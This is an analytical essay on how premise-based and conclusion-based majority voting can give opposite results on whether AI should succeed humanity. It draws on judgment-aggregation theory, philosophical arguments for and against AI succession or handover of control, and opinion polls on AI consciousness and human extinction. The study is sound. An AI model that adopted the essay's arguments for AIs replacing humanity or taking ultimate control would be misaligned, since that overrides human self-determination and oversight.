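# Premise-based and conclusion-based majority voting on whether AI should succeed humanity

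## How can a majority accept every reason for AI succession and still reject it?

Premise-based voting and conclusion-based voting are two ways for a group to decide a question whose answer depends on several other questions. In a premise-based vote, the members vote on each underlying question, and the group adopts the conclusion that follows logically from the results. In a conclusion-based vote, each member thinks through the underlying questions alone and votes only on the final decision. The two methods often agree, but they sometimes give opposite results from the same opinions. Legal scholars, philosophers and economists have studied that conflict since the 1980s.

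Suppose an electorate has to approve or refuse AI succession, in which AI systems take over the future and humanity comes to an end. The voters agree that three claims matter. The Consciousness premise is that the successor AI would be conscious. The Flourishing premise is that the successor AI would have lives that go well for it. The Extinction premise is that human extinction, with such successors in place, would not be bad enough to rule succession out. This last premise is worded negatively so that a yes on any of the three counts towards succession.

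The voters also share a connection rule, which states which answers on the premises make succession right. The basic rule requires all three premises. People can dispute that rule, but for now the voters take it as given. The scholars who developed the general theory wrote about courts, committees and legislatures, and applying it to AI succession is an extension.

### One electorate, two results

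Take an electorate with four blocs of voters.

| Bloc | Share of voters | Consciousness premise | Flourishing premise | Extinction premise | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 30% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Extinction objectors | 30% | yes | yes | no | no |
| Flourishing doubters | 30% | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rejecters | 10% | no | no | no | no |
| Total voting yes | | 90% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

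Each voter applies the connection rule correctly to their own three answers, yet each premise has majority support while only 30% of voters support succession.

The definitions in political philosopher Christian List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) cover any number of premises. Under the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and derives its decision from the results through the connection rule. In the example, the ballot would have three questions. All three pass, with 90%, 60% and 60%, so the electorate approves succession, although 70% of its members think succession is wrong.

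Under the conclusion-based procedure, each voter applies the connection rule privately and the group takes one majority vote on succession. 30% vote yes, so the group rejects succession. It forms no collective view about consciousness, flourishing or extinction. The two procedures diverge when they give opposite decisions on the same opinions, as they do here.

List ties the conclusion-based procedure to the idea that people who disagree deeply can still agree on what to do, and should keep their reasons private. An atheist may vote to protect a forest and still object to a declaration that the forest is God's creation. The premise-based procedure reflects the opposite idea, that a group should give the public reasons for what it does and decide on those reasons openly. The example electorate would have trouble doing this if it refused succession, because no single objection has a majority,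 so the 70% who are against could not write a joint explanation.

### Why the gap opens in one direction only

Under the basic rule, a majority cannot approve succession directly while rejecting one of the premises. Anyone who votes for succession accepts all three premises, so a majority for succession is also a majority for each premise, and a premise-based vote would approve succession too. Whenever the two procedures disagree, then, the premise-based vote approves succession and the conclusion-based vote rejects it.

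*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives the exact condition under which the two procedures diverge when there are two premises, and it extends directly to three. Leaving ties aside, they diverge if and only if the Consciousness, Flourishing and Extinction premises each have majority support but fewer than half of voters accept all three.

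The totals for the three premises do not determine s. In the example, 10% of voters reject the Consciousness premise, 40% the Flourishing premise and 40% the Extinction premise. If no voter rejected more than one premise, 90% of voters would reject a premise and only 10% would favour succession. If the rejections overlapped as much as possible, they would all come from the same 40% of voters, and 60% would favour succession. In general, s is at most the smallest of c, f and e, and at least c + f + e − 2 (or zero, if that sum is negative).

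The example does not require opinions to cluster in an unusual way. If voters' answers on the three premises were statistically independent, the share accepting all three, s, would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 32.4%, which is close to the 30% in the table. Large enough majorities on the premises prevent the conflict, because a majority must accept all three once the shares rejecting each premise add up to less than half of the electorate. With equal support for each premise, this happens when that support exceeds five sixths, or about 83%.

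*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes an extreme case. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Each premise therefore passes by two votes to one, but nobody supports buying the device. If an electorate voting on three premises for succession split into equal thirds in the same way, the premise-based procedure could approve succession without a single voter in favour.

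All of this treats a judgment as either yes or no, as List and Pettit define it. Real opinions come in degrees, which can produce the same puzzle in another way. Suppose a voter is 70% confident of each of the three premises and regards them as independent. This voter would answer yes to every question on the premise ballot. But their confidence that all three premises hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so they may sensibly vote against succession. An electorate made up entirely of such voters would unanimously accept each premise and reject succession.

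*The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) describes three policymakers voting on a drastic cut in car emissions. All three think the cut is justified only if serious warming is coming and new technology will not prevent it. Only one policymaker accepts both claims, but with modest confidence in each, and so should doubt that both are true. The direct vote then goes three to nothing against the cut, while the vote on the premises still favours it. The standard theory excludes such voters by assuming that anyone who accepts all three premises for succession also accepts succession.

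### From appeal courts to any group with reasons

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had come to the problem almost twenty years earlier, through a gap in legal theory. Most writers on judging imagined one judge deciding alone, although appeal courts sit in panels. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked what changes when several judges decide together, and near the end they described a criminal appeal. The defendant wants the court to overturn a conviction on two grounds: that the confession was coerced, and that the jury was improperly selected. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, Judge B accepts only the one about the jury, and Judge C rejects both. The defendant loses on each ground by two votes to one, so a court that votes ground by ground upholds the conviction. Yet A and B both think the trial was defective, and either would have reversed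 the conviction if sitting alone.

This appeal resembles the succession vote because one good ground is enough to overturn a conviction, just as one failed premise is enough to refuse succession. In the example electorate, 70% of voters find something wrong with succession, but they disagree about what it is, so no single objection wins a majority. Kornhauser and Sager thought it unfair to keep a defendant in prison because two judges could not agree on why the trial was bad. They also saw a case for voting ground by ground, since it helps a court develop a unified account of issues such as coerced confessions and treat later defendants alike. That benefit matters little for succession, because an electorate would approve it only once.

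Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, called the conflict the "doctrinal paradox", after the legal doctrine that links the issues in a case to its outcome. An example from that article, which List and Pettit use, has become the standard one. A plaintiff sues for breach of contract before three judges. By law the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge finds both a valid contract and a breach, the second finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but holds that the contract was invalid. Two of the three judges therefore find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds the defendant liable.

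In the same article, Kornhauser and Sager denied that either way of voting is always better. When the paradox arises, they wanted judges to face it openly, discuss factors such as how serious the consequences would be, and then take a "metavote" on which method should govern the case.

*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello 2017) reconstructs the same pattern from the actual votes of three of the nine justices in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case about an allegedly coerced confession and its effect on the trial. Poisson seems to have pointed out a problem with the same structure in 1837, before Kornhauser and Sager, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca noted one in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*.

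The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem from courts to groups in general, which makes it relevant to an electorate. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that it can face any group that bases its judgments on reasons, whatever the group's size and however many premises it considers. The problem arises whenever each premise has majority support but only a minority of the group accepts all of them. Pettit renamed it the "discursive dilemma". He chose "discursive" because the problem comes from reasoning together and doesn't require a legal doctrine, and "dilemma" because he saw it as a choice between two options that each have difficulties, rather than a strict paradox. A group that follows its vote on the conclusion makes a decision at odds with the premises its own members endorse, while a group that follows its votes on the premises does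 something most of its members reject.

Pettit preferred that the group reason collectively where it can, which favours voting on premises. In their 2004 article, Kornhauser and Sager objected to extending that preference to politics in general. In a court, doctrine fixes which propositions are the reasons and which is the outcome, but in politics people are often surer of the outcome than of any reason for it. They saw no reason to base the decision on the less certain judgments. The objection has some force for succession, since many voters would presumably be surer that humanity should not end than of anything they could say about machine consciousness.

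### An impossibility theorem

A group cannot avoid the choice by holding majority votes on both the premises and the conclusion. The example electorate would accept all three premises and the connection rule but reject succession, and those answers cannot all be right. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that many voting methods other than majority rule can also produce inconsistent results.

They considered a group of two or more people who judge a set of connected propositions. The set contains at least two separate propositions, the compound claim that both are true, and the denial of that compound claim. They then looked for a method of turning the members' judgments into group judgments that would meet these conditions:

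- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual views, provided that each member's own views are complete and logically sound.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views, so nobody's judgment has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

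List and Pettit also wanted the group to be as rational as its members. It should take a position on every proposition, never accept both a claim and its denial, and accept whatever follows logically from what it has accepted. They proved that no method meets all these conditions. The same reasoning applies to a conjunction of three premises, and therefore to the vote on succession.

If the example electorate required a two-thirds majority for every collective judgment, it would not contradict itself. It would accept the Consciousness premise with 90% and reject succession with 70%. But it would have no view on flourishing or extinction, because neither side reaches two thirds on either question.

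Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit themselves call it somewhat more controversial than the others. The premise-based procedure violates it, because majorities decide the premises but a majority vote on succession itself has no effect. The conclusion-based procedure violates completeness instead, because the group never takes a position on the premises. Each procedure therefore avoids the theorem's impossibility result by giving up a condition, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer giving up one over the other.

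### What it would take for a majority to be right

One way to choose between the procedures is to ask which more often leads to the right decision. In 1986, Kornhauser and Sager asked the related question of why three judges should be any better than one at finding the correct answer. The usual starting point is the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority voting that dates back to the eighteenth century.

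The theorem concerns a single yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability p, above one half, of judging the question correctly. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If both assumptions hold and the number of voters is odd, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any one member. Its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

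If p is 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This rises to about 75% with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. When p is below one half, adding voters reduces the majority's accuracy just as much. If p were 0.4, a majority of the 101 voters would be right only about 2% of the time.

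An electorate could apply the theorem to each premise in turn. The voting procedure then determines how the chances for each premise combine into a right or wrong decision on succession, but the theorem alone is not enough to determine which procedure does better.

The theorem is also meaningful only if judgments can be correct or incorrect, since p is the probability of a correct judgment. List therefore assumes, before comparing the procedures, that there is an independent fact about each premise and hence about the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager explained in 1986 why this assumption matters by distinguishing preferences from judgments. A parent who lets three children vote between the cinema and miniature golf wants to know what they prefer, and the children cannot be wrong about that in the ordinary way. Three stewards who vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another are trying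 to establish a fact outside themselves, and all three can get it wrong. It makes sense to ask whether one voting procedure is more accurate than another only in the stewards' case.

The Consciousness premise seems to be a factual question, since the successor AI would either be conscious or not, however hard it is to find out. The Flourishing premise mixes facts about the successors with a view of what makes a life good. The Extinction premise is a claim about value, and some voters may treat it as a preference for humanity to go on. If they do, the 60% in the table reflects what people want, and a large electorate has no errors to average out on that premise.

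Even without assuming a correct answer, there is reason to favor a conclusion-based vote when a group is only adding up preferences, because what counts then is the outcome its members prefer. Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* describes three friends choosing a restaurant. Two want the bistro, one for the food and one because it is nearby. Voting on each reason separately would send all three to the rib restaurant, since most of them think quality should decide and most think the ribs are better. No one would take that as grounds for overruling the two who want the bistro.

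Kornhauser and Sager defend the idea that questions about value can have correct answers. They point out that a person who holds that every human life is deeply and equally valuable thinks that someone who denies it is mistaken, not merely that their tastes differ. They add that correctness may rest on shared criteria, in the way that the rules of basketball fix the true score of a game in the park. Shared criteria are harder to find for the Extinction premise. Voters may agree that the badness of extinction matters to the decision without sharing any standard for how bad it would be. In that case, comparing accuracy requires assuming that moral questions have correct answers whether or not people agree on how to find them.

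## Do the three premises settle whether AI should succeed humanity?

So far the voters have taken the three premises and the basic connection rule as given. But in real arguments about succession, some defenders rely on different premises, and some critics could accept all three of these premises and still vote no.

### The case for succession

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* comes closest to an argument from the three premises. Shiller argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

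Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness. This assumption includes the Consciousness premise. The article only sketches a defence of it, arguing that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, a machine made of them should act as humans do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences.

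Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings. Evolution shaped people for survival, not well-being, so they age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Artificial creatures could be healthy, wise and caring. This assumption supports the Flourishing premise but goes beyond it, since a creature's own life could go well even if it were cruel to others.

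On extinction, Shiller relies on earlier philosophical work arguing that an early end to humanity is not bad in itself, and adds that this should be especially true if something better replaces it. The transition would also be gentle, without killing or coercion. Each generation would have fewer human children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

Shiller also needs the Future Beneficence Principle to show that people should replace themselves. It says that where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. The argument for it starts from something most people accept, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations. Heating the climate for profit is wrong even if the people who suffer from it would never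 have been born under a different policy. The duty must therefore concern how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, and can't be owed to particular people. Shiller finds it hard to see why such a duty would forbid lowering their well-being but never require raising it.

This principle serves as the connection rule, and it requires a comparison between human and AI lives that the three premises do not make. A voter could accept all three and still think that humans, perhaps with better medicine, would live just as well as the AI. That voter would have no reason to replace anyone, because the Extinction premise only removes an obstacle to succession. Shiller answers that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing human ones, and that human bodies will always need more land and food. Both are empirical predictions, and the three premises include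 neither.

Shiller's conclusion is also milder than the title suggests. Replacement would be "the good and decent thing", but perhaps not an obligation, and a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children anyway. Shiller also allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities for diversity. If so, nearly all of the benefit comes from handing over resources rather than from the last step to extinction.

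### Other routes to the same conclusion

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and prominent supporter of succession, argues differently. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives four steps: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

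None of the steps in Sutton's argument involves consciousness or flourishing. The argument is a prediction, and Sutton grants that some possible outcomes are bad, so it cannot show that succession is right. If his first step is correct, nobody could carry out the result of a humanity-wide vote either.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He sees a great transition in the universe, from things that replicate without understanding how they work to things that intelligent beings design. An abstract for his talk *The future of AI* urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replies that kinship would not be enough, because Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. This reply points to something the three premises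 leave out, which is how the successors would treat others.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", which *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, describes as an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella believes in a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, and speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. Potentia is not obviously the same as consciousness or flourishing. Consciousness seems decisive for the cosmologist Martin Rees, judging only by the title Faggella gave their podcast conversation in *Martin Rees*: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

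These writers also mean different things by succession. Sutton includes augmented humans. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who want posthumans to replace our species reject replacement by AI, because they hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the view that humans should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future. Humans could survive under that arrangement, in which case the Extinction premise would be irrelevant.

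### Accepting the premises and voting no

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about humanity. She can accept slow change in which each generation endorses the next, as when chimp-like ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps farm llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

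Shiller anticipates this kind of resistance and treats it as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. A commenter on Panickssery's essay similarly argues that having an innate preference is not the same as endorsing it, since people learn to suppress their built-in urge to hurt those who oppose them. The comparison with racism is weaker than it looks, though, because most people think it is fine to favour their own children but wrong to favour their own race, and Shiller does not show that favouring one's species is more like favouring one's race. Panickssery also doesn't claim that humans are worth more than AIs, and she wouldn't expect a stranger to prefer her family to their own. But in an all-human electorate, a preference for one's own kind would favour the same outcome for every voter, so it could work as a shared reason.

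People can also be attached to a way of life rather than to a species. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes testing whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. If it couldn't, families, lovers and enemies must have changed beyond recognition. This condition differs from Panickssery's because an AI might meet it and heavily modified humans might not.

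A voter could also accept all three premises and still oppose succession because other people have not consented to it. Some defenders of succession accept this ground for refusal. Shiller says the argument does not justify forcing replacement on living people, and Sutton wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that prominent researchers consider it impermissible even to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

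Consent is awkward to include in a premise-based vote. If consent requires at least a majority in favour of succession itself, it is missing whenever the two procedures disagree under the basic rule. Making such consent a condition would therefore block succession whenever it failed to win a majority in the direct vote, even if every other premise passed.

Some objections concern rights. Rost draws on the political philosopher David Estlund, who argues that knowing better than others does not give anyone the authority to rule them. Rost also uses Pettit's account of freedom, on which even a kind ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest the ruler's decisions. By the same reasoning, having better lives than humans would not give AIs a right to humanity's place. Teslo (2026) similarly complains in *Handing over humanity* that even optimistic visions of life after advanced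 AI leave little room for human self-determination. These objections apply most clearly while humans are living under AI rule. If humanity dwindled because every family freely chose artificial children, it would be harder to say whose rights were violated.

A voter could include all of these objections in the Extinction premise by answering that extinction is "bad enough" because it is unwanted, unjust, or the end of our own kind. But if that premise covers every possible objection, accepting it means accepting that nothing rules out succession, so the premise vote becomes nearly a direct vote on the conclusion. To keep the premises separate, the ballot needs a new one for each kind of objection: that people consent to succession, that it violates no rights, and that partiality to humans is not a good enough reason to refuse it.

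Adding a premise can change the result. Suppose 60% of the example electorate believe succession would violate people's rights. The original three premises would still pass, but a fourth premise, that succession would not violate people's rights, would fail with 40% support, and the premise-based vote would go against succession. If 60% accepted the fourth premise instead, the premise-based vote would still favour succession. But if a third of the original supporters rejected it, support for succession would fall from 30% to 20%.

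Adding premises also makes divergence harder to avoid. If every premise has the same level of support, the level that guarantees the two voting methods agree rises from about 83% with three premises to 87.5% with four and about 92% with six.

In *Democracy and Argument*, Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz raise the possibility that voters will bring in private criteria. Their example is a university department voting on whether a colleague deserves tenure, where only teaching and research are supposed to count. They ask whether a premise-based vote might be more accurate when some members have other concerns. This is plausible for tenure, because the university has the authority to decide what counts. Nobody has similar authority to decide what counts when voting on whether AI should succeed humanity, and a voter who cares about consent is not obviously breaking any rule.

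### Does flourishing require consciousness?

The Consciousness and Flourishing premises may not be separate. On one view, a life can go well only for a conscious being. Pleasure and suffering are the clearest examples of what makes lives better or worse, and both are experiences. An unconscious machine could run smoothly for a million years without benefiting from it.

The opposing view is that some things are good for a being whether or not it feels them. People commonly think that a person's life goes better if their aims succeed, even if they never learn of it. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, or in achievement and knowledge, then an unconscious AI with goals of its own might have welfare. Shiller's list of morally relevant traits includes creativity and philosophical insight as well as happiness. A defender of the first view can reply that these benefit only a conscious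 being, and that a system without experience doesn't really want anything. Much of the dispute depends on whether real desires require experience.

If flourishing requires consciousness, everyone who accepts the Flourishing premise must also accept the Consciousness premise. A majority for flourishing is then also a majority for consciousness, so removing the consciousness question from the ballot would never change the result. In the example electorate, every bloc that accepts flourishing also accepts consciousness.

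Some of the earlier figures then change, but the conflict between the procedures remains. With only two working premises, support above 75% for each is enough to prevent divergence. In the example, at least 20% of voters must favour succession, because the two groups of 60% overlap by at least that much. The earlier minimum of 10% required some voters to believe that unconscious successors would flourish. If opinions on flourishing and extinction were statistically independent, 36% would support succession, not 32.4%.

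If flourishing doesn't require consciousness, the Consciousness premise has a different problem. An unconscious AI's life could then go well for it, so also requiring consciousness for succession may look arbitrary without further explanation. One possible explanation is that only the welfare of conscious beings matters morally, or that it matters much more. But voters could disagree about that too.

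Organisers could separate the question of flourishing from the question of consciousness by asking whether the successor AI would have a good life *if* it were conscious. A voter who thinks machines can never be conscious might then answer yes on flourishing. The Flourishing premise would get more support than under the original wording, even though the voters and their opinions were the same.

### When every reason loses and succession wins

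The basic rule has one condition for extinction, but there are at least two ways to meet it. Some people think human extinction would not be bad if good successors existed. Others think it would be very bad, but that the successors' lives would be good enough to make up for it. Forethought, a research organisation, published a defence of handing the future to AIs that has the second structure. Its premise is that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential by default, so a handoff only has to be better than the alternative.

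Under a second connection rule, flourishing successors may replace humanity if extinction is not bad, or is bad but outweighed. Three voters all agree that the successors would be conscious and flourish.

| Voter | Extinction is not bad | Extinction is bad but outweighed | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | no | yes |
| Karl | no | yes | yes |
| Ruth | no | no | no |
| Result | loses 2 to 1 | loses 2 to 1 | wins 2 to 1 |

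A majority rejects each reason, so the premise-based procedure rejects succession, while the conclusion-based procedure approves it. This is the reverse of the result in the example electorate. It can happen in large groups too. If 35% of voters held Ines's view, 35% Karl's and 30% Ruth's, 70% would support succession but only 35% would accept each reason.

Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that denying that two claims are both true is the same as saying that at least one is false, so any result for a rule that requires every premise holds in reverse for a rule that requires only one. Under the basic rule, the premise-based procedure is more permissive than the conclusion-based one. It is more restrictive when the voters agree on everything except which of two sufficient reasons applies. If they also disagree about flourishing, the second rule combines both structures, and either procedure can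 be the more permissive one.

The reversal depends on how the second reason is worded. Ines rejects it only because it begins with the claim that extinction is bad. Suppose the question were instead whether the successors' good lives would outweigh *whatever* is bad about extinction. Ines thinks there is nothing to outweigh, so she could say yes, and so could Karl. Without anyone changing their mind, the reason would then pass by two votes to one, and the two procedures would agree on succession.

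### How far down should the vote go?

The Extinction premise as originally worded, that extinction "would not be bad enough to rule succession out", combines Ines's reason with Karl's. The group gets a different answer if it votes on this combined claim than if it votes on each reason separately. Bovens and Rabinowicz noticed the general problem. In their example, a group has to judge the claim "(A or B) and (C or D)". A majority rejects each of A, B, C and D, but there are majorities for "A or B" and for "C or D". Both ways of voting are premise-based, but the group rejects the whole claim if it votes on the four simple claims and accepts it if it votes on the two combined ones.

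The second rule for succession has this form. A is the claim that the successors would flourish because they would be happy, and B is the claim that they would flourish because they would achieve their aims. C is the claim that extinction is not bad, and D is the claim that it is bad but outweighed. Bovens and Rabinowicz's conditions do not determine the result of a direct vote, as two possible sets of opinions show.

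| Opinions | Vote on A, B, C and D | Vote on "A or B" and "C or D" | Direct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines accepts A and C, Karl accepts B and D, Ruth accepts none | refuse | approve | approve |
| Ines accepts A and C, Karl accepts only B, Ruth accepts only D | refuse | approve | refuse |

The direct vote matches the result from the more general questions in the first case and from the more specific ones in the second, so neither level of question consistently captures what voters think about succession overall. The conclusion-based procedure avoids this instability because each voter combines the claims privately.

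The effect is more troubling when voters agree that extinction would be bad. Suppose all three think it would be bad enough to rule out succession, but each for a different reason. Ines thinks it would end human culture. Karl thinks people's lives now get much of their meaning from the lives that will follow them. Ruth thinks the world would lose a distinctive kind of being.

Each of them could reasonably reject the other two reasons. For example, AIs might keep reading Shakespeare. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that human-like artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning lives that continue after our own. That would answer Karl's concern even if no humans remained. In reply to worries like Ruth's, Shiller says that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than people are.

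Each reason therefore loses by two votes to one. Voting on the reasons, the group finds nothing wrong with extinction, so the Extinction premise passes. If the voters also accept the other two premises, the group approves succession. Yet all three voters think extinction would be bad enough to rule out succession, and all three oppose it. If they had voted on the Extinction premise directly, they would have rejected it unanimously. The defendant in Kornhauser and Sager's appeal case lost in a similar way, because two judges found the trial defective but on different grounds.

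Asking more detailed questions can lead the group to reject a succession that every voter supports. Suppose all three voters support succession and believe the successor AI would be conscious, but each relies on a different theory of consciousness and thinks the other two are false. If they vote on the theories, each is rejected by two to one. The group then has no accepted basis for the Consciousness premise, so it refuses succession. Splitting the Extinction premise can instead lead the group to approve a succession that no voter wants.

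### What voters would have to agree on first

A premise-based vote has a clear meaning only if the voters already agree on what succession involves, including whether any humans remain and whether the process is voluntary, and on what would happen otherwise. Forethought suggests a deal in which current human values govern nearby space while AIs pursue the greatest possible value in distant regions. If a compromise like that is available, supporters of succession have to show that ending humanity is better than sharing the universe with it, which is much harder than showing that it is better than the status quo.

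The voters also have to decide which considerations count, how to word the premises that depend on each other, and how finely to divide them. Whoever makes those choices could affect the outcome, which is a problem of the same kind as strategic voting. Finally, the voters need a rule connecting the premises to the conclusion.

Another majority vote cannot safely settle the rule that the three premises together justify succession. Suppose Ines accepts all three premises and the rule. Karl accepts the premises but rejects the rule because he thinks succession also requires everyone's consent. Ruth accepts the rule but doubts that the successors would flourish. Every premise has a majority, and the rule passes by two votes to one, yet only Ines supports succession. Voting on the rule makes it a fourth premise, so the results on the premises can still conflict with a majority vote on the conclusion.

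Voters therefore have to agree almost unanimously on the rule, and on succession they plainly do not. Shiller and Panickssery could agree about what the successors would be like and how valuable their lives would be, and still disagree about what follows. A majority for all three premises would give Panickssery no reason to drop her objection. A direct vote doesn't need a shared rule, because voters like her can apply their own, though it also counts the votes of people whose rules make no sense. Until voters share a rule, a three-question ballot can show that majorities accept some of the main claims in the argument for succession, but not that the electorate accepts the argument.

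## Would public opinion on succession split in this way?

The example electorate is hypothetical. Real voters might reject one premise so widely that succession fails under both procedures, or accept all three so widely that it passes under both. Nobody has held such a vote, so the best evidence comes from opinion polls, which mostly cover one premise at a time.

### What separate polls can show

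Suppose three polls find that a share c of voters accepts the Consciousness premise, a share f accepts the Flourishing premise and a share e accepts the Extinction premise. None of the polls measures s, the share who accept all three and therefore favour succession under the basic rule, but together the results limit the values s could take.

By the limits given earlier, s is at most the smallest of c, f and e, and at least c + f + e − 2. For the example electorate, these limits are 60% and 10%, so polls that found the same c, f and e would be compatible with succession winning comfortably or losing heavily.

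The two procedures can diverge only if s is below one half. Polls in which c + f + e is 2.5 or more rule this out, because the lower limit on s is then at least one half. Polls also rule out divergence if any premise lacks a majority, because both procedures then reject succession.

However, separate polls cannot prove that opinion diverges. If every premise has a majority, the smallest of the three shares is also a majority, and s could be that large. Proving divergence requires asking the same people all the questions.

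### Polls on consciousness and flourishing

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the third wave, a survey of 1,099 US adults in November and December 2024, using a census-matched sample from the polling company Ipsos. Of the respondents, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was not, and 40% were not sure. Only 17% thought sentient AI already existed.

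Whether the Consciousness premise passes depends on the undecided 40%. It would pass with 58% of the remaining votes if they all abstained, and fail with 35% if they all voted no. Even 58% may overstate support for the premise, since a person can think that sentient AI is possible without expecting the particular AI that succeeds humanity to be sentient.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, the latter through the online research recruitment platform Prolific. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure and pain. The public's median estimates were a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, 30% that one would exist by 2034 and 60%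 by 2100. The researchers' median for 2100 was 70%.

How those probabilities would translate into votes depends on how sure people want to be before voting yes. At least half of the public respondents who gave a forecast for 2100 put the chance at 60% or more, so at least half would accept the premise if they only needed to think it more likely than not. But voters might reasonably want more confidence than that before letting AI succeed humanity. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67%. If voters applied that standard to the Consciousness premise, at most half of them would accept it.

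Neither survey asked whether an AI's life would go well for it, and there seems to be no good poll on the Flourishing premise. The nearest evidence is an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, in which 83% of Americans agreed with a statement from the pope's encyclical on AI that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean (YouGov, 2026). If those people were thinking of humanity's successors, Flourishing might well be the least popular of the three premises.

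They probably did not have successors in mind, though. Someone can think that a chatbot knows nothing about friendship and still expect very different machines to have friends one day. The poll also included statements both for and against AI, and majorities agreed with most of them, which suggests that respondents agreed easily. A better clue may come from Dreksler and colleagues, who warn that people may become more sceptical about AI experience when a question emphasises pleasure and pain. It would be hard to ask about flourishing without mentioning them, so the Flourishing premise might get less support than the Consciousness premise.

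### Polls on extinction

The evidence on extinction is clearer. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% said bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, gave respondents three answers to choose from. In one survey, they asked, "Would it be good or bad if humanity went extinct" in the next 100 years, and explained that this meant no human being would ever live again. They asked much the same question in their other surveys.

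| Sample | Date | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 US adults | July 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| 143 Chinese adults | February 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| 251 US adults | March 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

If everyone who did not answer "bad" accepted the Extinction premise, it would get between 30% and 34% of the vote, or about 22% using the figures from Schubert and colleagues. The premise would fail, and direct support for succession could be at most about a third.

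The samples are small, and the most recent has a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the premise would need another 16 points to reach half. Sampling bias is a bigger worry, because the US participants in the table came from Prolific. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to a Prolific sample as well, 64% denied that sentient AI existed, compared with 45% in the Ipsos sample. An error that large on extinction could change the result. The Chinese participants came from a different platform and gave nearly the same answers, which is somewhat reassuring.

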